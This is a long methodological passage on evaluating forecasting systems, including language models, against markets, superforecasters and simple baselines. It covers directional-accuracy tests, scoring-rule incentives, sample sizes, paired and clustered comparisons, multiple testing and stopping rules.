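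The objection about age is strongest for the database questions, where the comparison depends on the chain of models. On market questions, the superforecasters' 2024 lead over the market won't change, but it may not show how they would do against today's markets. Working in teams might have helped them, though the evidence is mixed. Good Judgment cites trials in which teams consistently beat individuals, while Schuler and colleagues found only a slight gain.

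A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that the comparison was unfair to the AI systems because it compared a single model with the median of a group. Averaging does give groups an advantage. If three people give probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to an event that happens, their Brier scores average 0.117, but their average forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09. The objection doesn't apply to Cassi's system, which also combines several models.

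When the Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity in July 2026, it acknowledged that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time and cautioned that the overlapping confidence intervals fit parity better than an AI lead. It promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December. On 19 November, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander still cited the July post as the ForecastBench result.

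Metaculus avoids this adjustment by having professionals and bots answer the same questions each season, but this makes the sample smaller. In spring 2026, ten professionals answered 99 of the 297 questions, and Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% interval for the bot team's score of −4.87 to 2.37. The result also depends on which humans the bots are compared with. Wilson reports that professionals took six of the top ten individual places in the summer, down from nine in the spring, while the two teams were almost level. An evaluator who chose one professional after seeing the results could make the best bot look better or worse than a human expert.

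Human experts can also be compared with the market, but a small set of related events is weak evidence. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) reports that Good Judgment's forecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on the day before the election, against 0.101 for Polymarket. The analysis covers only 16 races and assumes a Democratic win in Alaska, though the forecasters would still lead if the Republican won. About three quarters of the gap comes from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where Good Judgment gave the Democrat a better chance than the market did and the Democrat won. A single national swing could therefore account for much of the lead.

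An evaluator should choose the main baseline according to what the system would replace. If users currently rely on a market price, the plan should name the market, the exact time of the price and what to use if nobody has traded recently. If the system would replace a panel of experts, the experts should answer the same questions at the same time, and the plan should state how to combine their forecasts. A base rate from earlier questions is worth reporting in either case, because it takes little work to compute and shows how much of the score came from easy questions.

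## Testing forecasts of direction

Studies of prices and economic statistics often report the percentage of rises and falls that a system predicted correctly. This hit rate is easy to understand, and readers can compare it across shares, currencies and indicators measured in different units. It also matters to traders, who have to decide whether to buy or sell. But it ignores how confident the system was, and it encourages readers to compare the system with a coin flip, which is right 50% of the time.

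A coin flip is a fair comparison only if rises and falls are equally common. Share prices rise more often than they fall, and the imbalance grows with the horizon because the trend adds up faster than the random movements around it. Suppose an index's daily log returns are independent and normally distributed, with an annual mean of 8% and standard deviation of 16%. Over t years, the log return has a mean of 8t% and a standard deviation of 16√t%, so the chance of a rise is Φ(0.5√t), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

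| Horizon | Chance of a rise |
|---|---|
| One day | 51% |
| One month | 56% |
| Six months | 64% |
| One year | 69% |
| Five years | 87% |

Someone who always predicts "up" gets a hit rate equal to the share of cases that rise, without looking at any data. The evaluator has to choose the baseline direction in advance, for example by taking whichever direction was more common in the years before the test. If 60% of cases in the test period are falls, always predicting "up" scores 40%. A system that scores 45% then beats this baseline but does worse than the 50% expected from coin flips.

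### The Pesaran–Timmermann test

*A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 1992) introduced the standard test of directional accuracy. Its null hypothesis is that the directions a system predicts are independent of the directions that occur.

| | Price rose | Price fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System said "up" | 105 | 55 | 160 |
| System said "down" | 19 | 21 | 40 |
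| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

The system is right on 126 of 200 calls, a hit rate of 63%. The standard error for guessing by coin flip on 200 calls is 3.5 percentage points, so 63% is 3.7 standard errors above 50%.

This system says "up" 80% of the time, however, and prices rose 62% of the time. Even if its calls were unrelated to the outcomes, many of them would be right. With x for the share of "up" calls and y for the share of rises, the expected hit rate under independence is

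P* = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) = 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 57.2%

The test compares this with the actual hit rate P:

statistic = (P − P*) / √(V(P) − V(P*))

V(P) = P*(1 − P*) / n

V(P*) = [(2y − 1)² x(1 − x) + (2x − 1)² y(1 − y)] / n + 4xy(1 − x)(1 − y) / n²

V(P) is the variance of the hit rate. The formula subtracts V(P*) because P* comes from the same sample. If prices happen to rise unusually often, a system that mostly predicts "up" gets a higher hit rate and a higher P*, so the difference between them varies less than the hit rate does. In the example, V(P) is 0.001224 and V(P*) is 0.000474, so the statistic is 0.058 / √0.00075 = 2.1. In a large sample, this corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.017.

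Prices rose after 66% of the system's "up" calls and after 47.5% of its "down" calls. The correlation between calls and actual price directions is 0.15, and the statistic is approximately √n times this correlation.

We can compare the system with the always-up rule using only the 40 cases in which the system said "down", because the two agree on all the others. The system was right in 21 of them and always-up in 19. A fair coin tossed 40 times has a 44% chance of coming up heads at least 21 times. This comparison is called McNemar's test.

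| Reference | Reference hit rate | Result for the system | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 3.7 standard errors above | 0.0001 |
| Independent calls, 80% of them "up" | 57.2% | Statistic of 2.1 | 0.017 |
| Always "up" | 62% | 21 of 40 differing cases right | 0.44 |

The same 200 calls can therefore be reported as an overwhelming success, a moderate success or no success. They contain some information about direction, but someone who already assumes that prices will rise would gain almost nothing by switching to the system. A system can pass the Pesaran–Timmermann test while being less accurate than always-up. If this system's "down" calls had been right 45% of the time, with the same shares of calls and rises, its hit rate would have been 60%, against 62% for always-up. With 800 cases, it would still have passed the test, with a statistic of 2.0.

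An evaluator should therefore choose the comparison before the outcomes are known. The always-up rule is the right comparison if the system would replace a policy of holding shares. The Pesaran–Timmermann test suits a developer who wants to know whether the system has picked up any signal. The evaluator should also specify in the plan whether the test is one-sided and how to treat cases with no change. The Python library statsmodels, for example, runs a two-sided test by default and counts only values above zero as "up", so an unchanged unemployment rate would count as a fall.

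With enough data, a tiny relationship becomes significant, so it helps to report the effect size too. Sitthiyot and Holasut (2023) compare several skill scores for this purpose in *A simple method for joint evaluation of skill in directional forecasts*. The simplest, the Peirce score, is the share of rises that the system called "up" minus the share of falls that it called "up". In the example this is 0.85 − 0.72 = 0.12, and for an always-up rule it is 1 − 1 = 0.

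One study applied its own index to forecasts of Thai growth and inflation by three official bodies, covering 2001 to 2021. All three had some skill at predicting the direction of change. When a hit also required the outcome to fall within 0.5% of the forecast, they did at best little better than intelligent guesswork. The width of such a band is another threshold that an evaluator could set to get the result they want.

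### Constant calls, small samples and long runs

The Pesaran–Timmermann test cannot grade a system that always forecasts "up". The expected hit rate then equals the share of outcomes that were up, which is also the actual hit rate. The variances of the two rates are equal too, so the test statistic is 0/0. *Directional Accuracy Tests*, part of the documentation for the R package tstests, warns that the test does not work with constant forecasts. The plan should therefore specify how to grade a system that never changes its forecast. The simplest rule is to count constant forecasts as no evidence of directional skill.

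The normal approximation is poor for a system that almost always predicts "up", because the result depends so much on its few "down" predictions. Suppose prices fall in 76 of 200 cases, and a system predicts "down" only twice and is right both times. The statistic is 1.82, which is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. But two cases picked at random would both be falls with probability (76/200) × (75/199), or 14%.

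An older test, published by the economists Henriksson and Merton in 1981, avoids the approximation. It treats the number of falls and the number of "down" calls as fixed and gives the exact probability of getting at least this many "down" calls right by chance. That probability is 14% for the system with two "down" calls, and 2.8% instead of 1.7% for the system with forty. The test is preferable when the sample is small or either call is rare.

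Both tests assume that cases are independent over time. But many economic series, and forecasts of them, move in long runs, so two unrelated series can agree for months by coincidence. Pesaran and Timmermann addressed this problem in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables* (working paper 2006, journal version 2009). They simulated pairs of unrelated series and ran the 1992 test at the 5% level. When successive values had a correlation of 0.5, the test found a relationship in 7% to 11% of samples. When the correlation was 0.8, it found one in 15% of samples with 20 observations and in about 24% of samples with 50 or more, so collecting more data did not reduce the error.

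The 1992 test is nearly the same as a regression of the outcomes on the calls. Their remedy adds earlier outcomes and calls to that regression, so that only the part of the relationship that past values don't explain counts as evidence. With a correlation of 0.8, this reduced the false positive rate to between 5% and 7%. When they widened the standard errors without adding the earlier values, the rate was still 10% to 15% in the smaller samples.

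The correction changed the conclusions about real forecasts made from 1992 to 2005, in which American professional forecasters predicted which range GDP growth would fall into. The uncorrected tests found strong evidence that the forecasters could predict growth in the current year. After the correction, that evidence was robust only when growth was divided into four ranges, and there was no evidence that they could predict the following year's growth. The same problem arises when forecasts of a series overlap.

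Testing many series together also requires deciding how to pool them. *Variable Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regressions with Parameter Instability* (2023), for example, uses a pooled version of the Pesaran–Timmermann test. If all the cases go into one table, a system can pass even if it never changes its forecast for any series. Suppose one share rises in 70 of 100 weeks and another in 30 of 100. A system that always predicts "up" for the first and "down" for the second has a hit rate of 70%, and the pooled statistic is 5.7. It has distinguished the two shares but has shown no ability to predict when either will rise. Shares also tend to move together, so 100 shares on one day provide much less evidence than 100 independent cases.

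A directional test also ignores the size of the moves. *A trading approach to testing for predictability* (Anatolyev and Gerko, 2005) replaces the direction of the outcome with the return. Its statistic is √n times the correlation between the returns and the calls, coded +1 for "up" and −1 for "down". It can be read as the standardised excess profit of a trader who buys on "up" and sells short on "down", compared with what unrelated calls with the same share of "up" would earn.

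Suppose that in the 200-call example, prices move 2% in either direction after "up" calls, but either fall 1% or rise 4% after "down" calls. The average return is then 0.6% after "up" calls and 1.4% after "down" calls. The system still predicts direction better than chance, so the Pesaran–Timmermann statistic remains 2.1. The Anatolyev–Gerko statistic is −2.1 because the largest moves, the 4% rises, all follow "down" calls.

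| Test | What it can show | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar, against always-up | The system is right more often than a constant call | The system would replace that constant call |
| Pesaran–Timmermann, 1992 | Calls and directions are related | Large samples with both calls well represented |
| Henriksson–Merton | Calls and directions are related | Small samples, or one call is rare |
| Pesaran–Timmermann, 2009 | Calls and directions are related, beyond what past values explain | Outcomes or calls come in long runs |
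| Anatolyev–Gerko | Returns are higher after "up" than after "down" | Large moves matter more than small ones |

### An 80% hit rate in a rising market

*When Directional Accuracy Lies* (Cheung, 2026) shows how misleading a raw hit rate can be. The project fine-tuned TimesFM, a Google model pretrained on many kinds of time series, on share prices. An early version seemed to predict direction correctly about 80% of the time, while later versions specialising in single sectors fell towards 50%. Cheung decided that the 80% figure was suspicious, rather than the lower ones, partly because an earlier study of financial fine-tuning had reported only about 54% at short horizons.

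The 80% was actually 77.8%, or roughly 35 correct calls on about 45 windows. Cheung recreated the conditions by training on data from 2014 to 2023, when the market mostly rose, and testing on data from 2024 to 2026. The results below are for shares the model had not seen in training.

| Horizon, trading days | Always-up hit rate | Model's hit rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.684 | 0.559 | −0.125 |
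| 32 | 0.629 | 0.526 | −0.103 |
| 64 | 0.636 | 0.530 | −0.106 |
| 128 | 0.704 | 0.626 | −0.078 |

At 128 trading days, about six months, always predicting a rise was right 70.4% of the time, and the model was right 62.6%. If the original 45 windows were independent and had the same base rate, always predicting a rise would have had an 18% chance of getting at least 35 right, compared with about one in several thousand for coin flips.

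The always-up rate of 68% at eight days is surprisingly high, since a steady trend has little effect over so short a period. The windows may have fallen on a few dates when most shares rose together. Cheung acknowledges that the design undersamples short horizons. The share lists also contain only companies that were in the indices when the data were collected. Leaving out companies that had dropped out after doing badly raises the base rate further.

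Cheung's main benchmark used three successive test periods, with shares from the NASDAQ-100 and the S&P 500. At seven horizons from 2 to 128 days, the fine-tuned model's lead over always predicting a rise ranged from −8.1 to +6.1 percentage points on the NASDAQ-100 and from −1.7 to +1.9 on the S&P 500. Every lead's uncertainty interval included zero. The 6.1-point lead came at the four-day horizon, and an evaluator who could choose the horizon after seeing the results could have presented that figure as the main finding.

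The data provide very little evidence about skill at the 128-day horizon. The model and the always-up rule differ only when the model predicts "down", which happened in 5, 5 and 20 cases in the three periods for unseen S&P 500 shares. With five differing cases, even a 5–0 result has a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, so neither could have been significantly more accurate in the first two periods. Cheung doesn't claim significance for direction at this horizon. The results are not evidence of skill, but they don't rule out a small amount.

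Cheung also tested whether separate models for each sector would beat one model trained on all shares, and describes this secondary hypothesis as preregistered. The registered test compared the size of their errors on unseen S&P 500 shares at 128 days. The sector models were significantly worse in two of the three periods (p < 0.001 in both) but not in the other (p = 0.30). Cheung concludes that specialisation hurt, which is probably right, but the test as described did not specify how to combine the results from the three periods.

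### Weighting direction by the size of the move

Some evaluations of language models combine direction and size in one score. LiveMacroEval, the benchmark in which models estimate economic statistics before their release, has a directional score of this kind. Zhao and colleagues first turn each estimate into a predicted stock-market move. They take the gap between the model's estimate and economists' median expectation, and multiply it by the market's typical past response to such a surprise. The outcome r is the actual move in S&P 500 futures from five minutes before the release to thirty minutes after it. Then

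directional score = Σ |r| × 1{predicted and actual moves have the same sign} / Σ |r|

A correct call on a 1% move counts ten times as much as one on a 0.1% move. Over many releases, the best call is therefore the sign of the expected move, even if the opposite direction is more likely. If a release has a 60% chance of raising the market by 0.2% and a 40% chance of lowering it by 0.6%, the expected move is −0.12%, so the best call is "down", although an ordinary hit rate would favor "up". This weighting suits a trader, but the size of the predicted move does not affect the score. A model whose forecast exactly matches the economists' also gets no credit, because its predicted move is zero. It would score better by shifting its estimate slightly in either direction.

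Zhao and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of any predictor whose calls are independent of the outcome. This is true only if the predictor says "up" half the time or upward moves account for half of the total movement. If upward moves account for 60%, always saying "up" scores 0.6. The benchmark therefore needs the always-up score as a reference, just as an unweighted hit rate does.

The directional score produced a very different ranking from the benchmark's main score, which compares the squared error of the predicted market move with the squared error of predicting no move. A positive main score means the model did better than the economists' median.

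| Model | Main score | Directional score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | 0.572 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | 0.388 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | 0.430 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | 0.567 |

Qwen3-80B came last of the four on the main score but second on direction, almost level with GPT-5. Zhao and colleagues explain that a model can limit its squared error by staying close to the economists' forecasts, even when it often gets the direction wrong. They show that the main score is positive exactly when κ < 2φ and highest when κ = φ, where κ is the typical size of the predicted moves relative to the actual ones and φ measures how well the two line up (1 for perfect agreement in direction and proportion, 0 for none). A model with φ = 0.2 therefore scores highest when its predicted moves are typically a fifth as large as the actual ones.

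A later test in July and August 2026 illustrates this. A team of agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a single GPT-5 agent each predicted the direction of the surprise correctly 54% of the time. The team's predicted surprises were about a third as large as GPT-5's, and its main score was +0.020, compared with −0.118 for GPT-5. The test covered only about a month of releases, so it is stronger evidence of how the score works than of which system is better.

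The published error bars on the directional score don't settle the ranking. They reflect uncertainty about how the market responds to each statistic, but they hold the set of releases fixed, so they leave out the role of chance in which releases occurred. The score also depends on how the market reacts, so a model that predicted every statistic perfectly would still lose points whenever shares moved opposite to their usual response.

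### Multiplying direction by magnitude

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, use a score that does reward getting the size right. The system submits a forecast return p, and the actual return is y. If the signs differ or p is zero, the score is 0. Otherwise it is

score = 2 × min(|p|, |y|) / (|p| + |y|)

on a scale that they multiply by 100. If a share rises 5%, a forecast of +3% gets 75 points, +0.5% gets 18, and −1% gets none.

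This rewards bold forecasts. Suppose a system estimates that a share has a 51% chance of rising 5% and a 49% chance of falling 5%. The expected return is only +0.1%, but submitting that number scores an average of 2 points, while submitting +5% scores 51. Once the system has chosen a direction, the best size to submit depends only on how large the move would be if that direction were right, not on the chance of being wrong.

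The score can also reward the less likely direction. Suppose a share has a 40% chance of rising exactly 2%, a 30% chance of falling 1% and a 30% chance of falling 10%. A fall is more likely, and the expected return is −2.5%. Yet a forecast of +2% gets 40 points on average, while the best forecast of a fall gets 35, because a single number can't match both possible falls.

Most of a share's movement is unpredictable, so a good forecast of the expected return should be much smaller than the actual move. Guo and colleagues nevertheless count it as a weakness that existing models predict moves typically 14% to 44% as large as those that occur. They then trained two models with the study's score as the reward, and the typical ratio of predicted to actual size rose to 79% for the smaller model and 86% for the larger one. Closer agreement in size accounted for about 80% of the improvement in score.

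| Forecasts | Direction correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, untrained | 65.1% | 24.0 |
| The same forecasts, rescaled for each horizon | 65.1% | 34.2 |
| Smaller model, trained | 72.1% | 47.0 |
| Trained forecasts, shuffled among shares | 51.2% | 28.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 81.6% | 52.4 |
| Larger model, trained | 78.3% | 54.7 |

Guo and colleagues multiplied the untrained model's forecasts by a constant for each horizon, which raised its score by 10 points without changing the direction of any forecast. Training raised the score by more than twice as much, so the trained model had learned more than to predict larger moves. They also shuffled the trained model's forecasts among shares with the same horizon, which removed nearly all the information about individual shares. The shuffled forecasts still outscored the untrained model's, even though the untrained model got the direction right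 far more often. The larger trained model beat Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on the combined score but did worse on direction. The trained models' lead on the combined score is partly because only they were trained on it.

Rises made up 51% of the test cases, so a coin flip is close to the right baseline here. The high hit rates in the table have another cause, which is how Guo and colleagues selected the cases. They kept a case only if the evidence available beforehand supported the move that later occurred. A system that followed that evidence would look accurate on these cases even if the evidence were worthless. No directional test can correct for this, because the selection itself creates a relationship between the calls and the outcomes.

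In the last test period, 130 of 412 candidate cases passed the selection. On all 412 rather than only those 130, the trained larger model's score fell from 54.2 to 35.2, though it still came first. The trained smaller model's score fell from 46.5 to 25.9, below the 28.3 scored by a simple rule that assumes recent price trends will continue.

An evaluator who cares about both direction and size can avoid these incentives by asking for more than one number. The evaluator can use the Brier score to grade the probability that the price will rise, and CRPS to grade quantiles of the return. If the system has to submit a single return, the evaluator should say beforehand that this number should be the expected return, and grade it by squared error.

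## Setting the sample size, the comparison test and the stopping date

An evaluator who has settled the questions, the score and the baseline still has to decide how many questions to ask. That depends on the smallest gap worth detecting and on how much the gap varies from question to question. For each question, subtract one forecaster's squared error from the other's. If these differences have a standard deviation of σ, their average over n independent questions has a standard error of σ/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ (80% "power") with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the evaluator needs

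n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 7.85 × σ²/δ²

The table uses σ = 0.15. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated the one-sided figures for their own benchmark.

| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed, two-sided test | Questions needed, one-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 442 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,766 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 7,064 | 5,567 |

A gap of 0.02 is realistic. Superforecasters led GPT-4.5, then the best model on ForecastBench, by that much when Bastani and colleagues compared them in October 2025.

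The required sample size depends as much on σ as on the gap. If a system's forecast differs from the market price by d, and the event has true probability q, the difference in squared errors has a standard deviation of 2d√(q(1 − q)). For a 15-point disagreement, this is 0.15 if the event has even odds but only 0.065 if it has a 95% chance. Dominus gives a 95% interval of 0.0016 to 0.0354 for the superforecasters' lead over the market on 57 questions, which also implies a σ of about 0.065. Such a low value is plausible because these forecasters had seen market prices and ForecastBench has many questions with prices near 0 or 100%. With σ that small, 83 questions would be enough to detect a gap of 0.02. It is therefore worth estimating σ from earlier questions of the same kind before fixing n.

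Published samples are often much too small for the gaps they report. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Most of the tests are backtests, but the team also ran the system on open prediction markets for a week in August 2025 and scored the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August. The system had a Brier score of 0.1002, and the market price had 0.1111. With σ = 0.15, the standard error of the gap would be 0.019, and detecting a gap of 0.011 would take almost 1,500 markets. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that 64 markets are too few to separate the two. The sample was large enough to show that the system needed web search, because its Brier score without search was 0.3609.

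Small samples also exaggerate the gaps that reach significance. With 64 markets and σ = 0.15, a gap must be at least 0.037 to be significant. A system with a true lead of 0.02 would reach that threshold about 19% of the time, and its reported lead would then be at least 1.8 times the true one.

### Paired comparisons and the Diebold–Mariano test

These sample sizes assume that both forecasters answer the same questions. Some questions are hard for everyone, and subtracting one forecaster's squared error from the other's on each question removes much of the variation this causes. If each forecaster's squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.72, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. If the forecasters answered separate sets of questions, the evaluator would need about 1,570 questions for each forecaster instead of 442 shared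 ones.

Comparing two separate confidence intervals loses this advantage. On 442 shared questions, Brier scores of 0.10 and 0.12 would have 95% intervals of 0.081 to 0.119 and 0.101 to 0.139. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference between the scores is 0.006 to 0.034, which excludes zero.

Alur and colleagues test the differences with a bootstrap, which estimates the role of chance by resampling the data. They shift the differences so that they average zero, draw 10,000 random samples of questions with replacement, and count how often a sample's average is at least as large as the observed one. They note that this test does not account for randomness in the language model. Scores varied widely from run to run, even over 1,610 questions, so their system averages ten runs. The number of runs is another rule to fix in advance.

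For repeated forecasts of one series, the usual paired test is one that the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. Let dₜ be the difference between the two forecasters' losses at time t, where the loss can be squared error or another score, and let d̄ be its average over T forecasts. Then

DM = d̄ / √(V/T), where V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γₖ is the covariance between differences k periods apart, and h is the forecast horizon. The formula includes the covariances because neighbouring forecasts made h periods ahead cover overlapping periods. If the two forecasters are equally accurate, the statistic is approximately standard normal in large samples. With h = 1, the test is essentially an ordinary paired t-test.

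Suppose two systems forecast the same weekly event three weeks ahead, for 100 weeks. One scores better by 0.03 on average, and the weekly score differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. A test that ignores the overlap between forecast periods gives a statistic of 0.03/0.015 = 2.0, which is just significant at the 5% level. If the differences have a correlation of 2/3 one week apart and 1/3 two weeks apart, the variance of the average difference triples and the statistic falls to 1.15, with a p-value of 0.25.

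The test assumes that the average difference, its variance and its correlations over time stay the same. Upgrading a system partway through the evaluation can break this assumption. Metaculus allows developers to update their bots during a tournament, so a season's average may combine results from different versions of the same bot.

The comparison test should also use the primary score. In a study of business forecasts, Islam and Mohammed ranked methods by one error measure and ran the Diebold–Mariano test on another. Two methods beat the company's baseline in the ranking but did significantly worse than it in the test.

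The test pooled 126 errors per method for the market total and 66,068 for individual customers. This difference helps explain why no method significantly beat the baseline on the total but nineteen did on customers. With tens of thousands of errors, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant, so a report should give the size of the gap along with the p-value.

### Related questions count for less

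Those 66,068 errors were not independent either, because a change in demand can affect thousands of customers in the same month. The small-sample correction that Islam and Mohammed used deals with correlation over time but not between customers. As a check, they averaged the differences within each calendar month and reran the test on the 25 monthly averages, and all nineteen methods remained significantly better.

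Forecasting benchmarks often have a similar problem. Fifty questions about one election are not fifty observations, because one night's result settles most of them. The design effect measures how much information such overlap costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of questions per event and ρ is the correlation between score differences on questions about the same event. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent questions. With ten elections, 50 questions on each and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 10.8, so the 500 questions are equivalent to about 46 independent ones.

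| Questions per event | Design effect (ρ = 0.2) | Events needed to match 442 independent questions | Total questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 442 | 442 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 160 | 800 |
| 50 | 10.8 | 96 | 4,800 |

If the correlation between questions about the same event is 0.2, those questions together provide at most as much information as 1/0.2 = 5 independent questions, however many the evaluator writes. Adding questions about new events therefore increases the effective sample size much more than adding questions about old ones.

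The total number of forecasts can be misleading. Alur and colleagues' main market benchmark has 1,610 questions, but they cover only 322 markets, each asked about on five dates. In ForecastBench (2025), each language model gave about 11,250 forecasts per question set. About 8,000 of these came from 250 combination questions, each of which paired two database questions and required four forecasts at each of eight horizons.

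A cluster bootstrap accounts for correlation between related questions. Before the outcomes are known, the evaluator assigns every question to a cluster, such as an election, a company or a data series. A program then draws whole clusters at random with replacement, as many as there are in the original data, and calculates the average score difference. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages forms the 95% confidence interval. For a single time series, a block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive dates instead of clusters. Each run should be at least as long as the overlap between forecasts.

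Neither method works well with only a few clusters, and intervals based on fewer than about 30 are often too narrow. With one election, every draw returns the same data, so the interval has no width. The evaluator can then report which forecaster did better on that election but cannot estimate how the two would compare on others.

In its bot tournament, Metaculus takes the simpler precaution of giving less weight to some questions whose outcomes may be correlated. In spring 2026, removing the weights left the same bots in the top ten, with only the eighth and tenth trading places. Weights limit how much one event can affect the average, but they don't correct the standard error for any correlation that remains.

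### Testing many systems

An evaluation with one planned claim, such as "system A beats the market price", needs one paired test and no correction for multiple tests. The chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of tests. After its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus surveyed bot developers and tested 33 features of their bots for a link with performance. Four features had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after correction. If none of the features mattered and the tests were independent, four or more p-values would fall below 0.05 about 8% of the time.

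The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive within the same 5% limit but finds more true effects. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Dominus applied to 527 entries, is more lenient than either because it allows some false discoveries.

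Suppose five systems have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.30 against the same baseline. Four are significant without correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg, two with Holm and one with Bonferroni.

Leaderboards raise a different question, which is whether the best of many systems really beats the baseline. The economist Halbert White published a test for this in 2000, known as the reality check. It takes the largest average lead on the board and asks how often luck would produce one as large:

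1. Resample the questions, or whole clusters of them, using the same draw for every system.
2. Calculate each system's average lead in the new sample and subtract its lead in the real data, so that no system has a true advantage.
3. Record the largest of these leads.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The p-value is the share of recorded leads that are at least as large as the real one.

When every system answers the same questions, their results are correlated, which the Bonferroni correction doesn't account for. With 50 systems, Bonferroni requires the best one to be 3.1 standard errors ahead in a one-sided test. If the systems' results have a correlation of 0.8, about 2.5 standard errors is enough.

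White's test loses power when a leaderboard contains many poor systems, because the second step treats each of them as if it were as good as the baseline. Peter Hansen's 2005 version divides each system's lead over the baseline by its standard error and prevents clearly inferior systems from raising the threshold for significance. It suits public leaderboards better, since anyone can enter a weak system.

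| Claim | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| One named system beats one named baseline | A single paired test |
| Several named systems each beat the baseline | Holm |
| A list of leaderboard entries that beat the baseline | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| The best entry on a leaderboard beats the baseline | Hansen's test, or White's |

Evaluators can also choose the best system on one set of questions and test it on another, as Metaculus does for its bot team. This removes the need for a correction but leaves fewer questions for the final test (99 of the 297 in spring 2026).

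None of these methods identifies the best system when the top scores are close. That tournament's top ten bots had average scores ranging from 13.2 to 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide, and Metaculus concluded that none was clearly better than the rest.

### When to stop

When scores change every night, as ForecastBench's do, anyone who wants to report a result can wait for a good one. If two forecasters are equally good and someone repeats a 5% significance test as outcomes come in, the chance of at least one significant result is 14% with five evenly spaced tests, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty. A lead of any size is even easier to find. Someone who checks the ranking of the two forecasters continuously from the 225th independent question to the 900th has about a 5/6 chance of seeing a particular one ahead at some point.

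In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, and commentators cited the leaderboard as evidence that AI had matched or overtaken superforecasters. Good Judgment pointed out that three of the four had fallen below the median by mid-April. The leaderboard also covered only questions built from databases, so it did not measure how the models did on market questions.

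Luck could easily explain the change. If the 225 resolved questions that the preliminary board requires were independent and σ were 0.15, the standard error would be 0.01. A model that was really 0.005 worse than the superforecasters would then have a 31% chance of appearing ahead after those 225 questions, and a 16% chance after 900. Four models that answer the same questions share much of their luck, so their scores are likely to rise and fall together. Good Judgment calls the March result "noise in a small sample", which is plausible, but a small slip in April does not show that the models were clearly worse either.

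The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on 16 July also followed a change in the lead. On 29 June, according to Dominus, Cassi AI's system passed the superforecasters on market questions for the first time. This lead looks more durable than the one in March, since Cassi's system was still ahead on 11 August.

The simplest remedy is to choose a single date for the headline result in advance. Outsiders can easily check this, but fewer questions may have resolved by then than planned. The alternative is to stop at a fixed number of questions, counting only those whose scheduled closing date has passed, because questions that close early can favour one answer.

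ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a model to its main leaderboard because Bastani and colleagues found that estimates take about that long to become reliable. GPT-5, for example, first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on 20 October. The wait prevents very early claims but does not set a stopping date after that.

An evaluator who wants to check results several times can use a stricter significance threshold than for a single check. With five evenly spaced checks, requiring a p-value below 0.016 each time keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%.

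Some tests remain valid however often the evaluator looks. One kind works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each outcome, bets a fraction λ of the current total on the system beating the baseline. If dᵢ is the baseline's squared error minus the system's on question i, then

total after n questions = (1 + λd₁) × (1 + λd₂) × … × (1 + λdₙ)

With λ = 0.5, a question on which the baseline's squared error is 0.25 and the system's is 0.09 raises the total by 8%. If the system has no true advantage on any question, the chance that the total ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the total every night and announce a lead as soon as it reaches $20.

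This freedom means using more questions. With a true gap of 0.02, σ = 0.15 and a nearly ideal λ, an 80% chance of reaching $20 requires roughly 500 questions, compared with 348 for a one-sided test at a fixed sample size. A group of related questions should count as one bet on their average difference.

### Showing that two forecasters are equally good

In FutureEval's spring 2026 comparison, the bots trailed the professionals by 1.25 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. Metaculus warns that this "should not be confused with a tie". The published interval implies that the 99 questions gave 80% power only for gaps of about 5 points or more. Detecting a true gap of 1.25 points with the same power would take about 1,650 questions.

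To show that two forecasters are equivalent, an evaluator first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The forecasters count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that the first forecaster is worse than the second by more than the margin and one to rule out that it is better by more than the margin.

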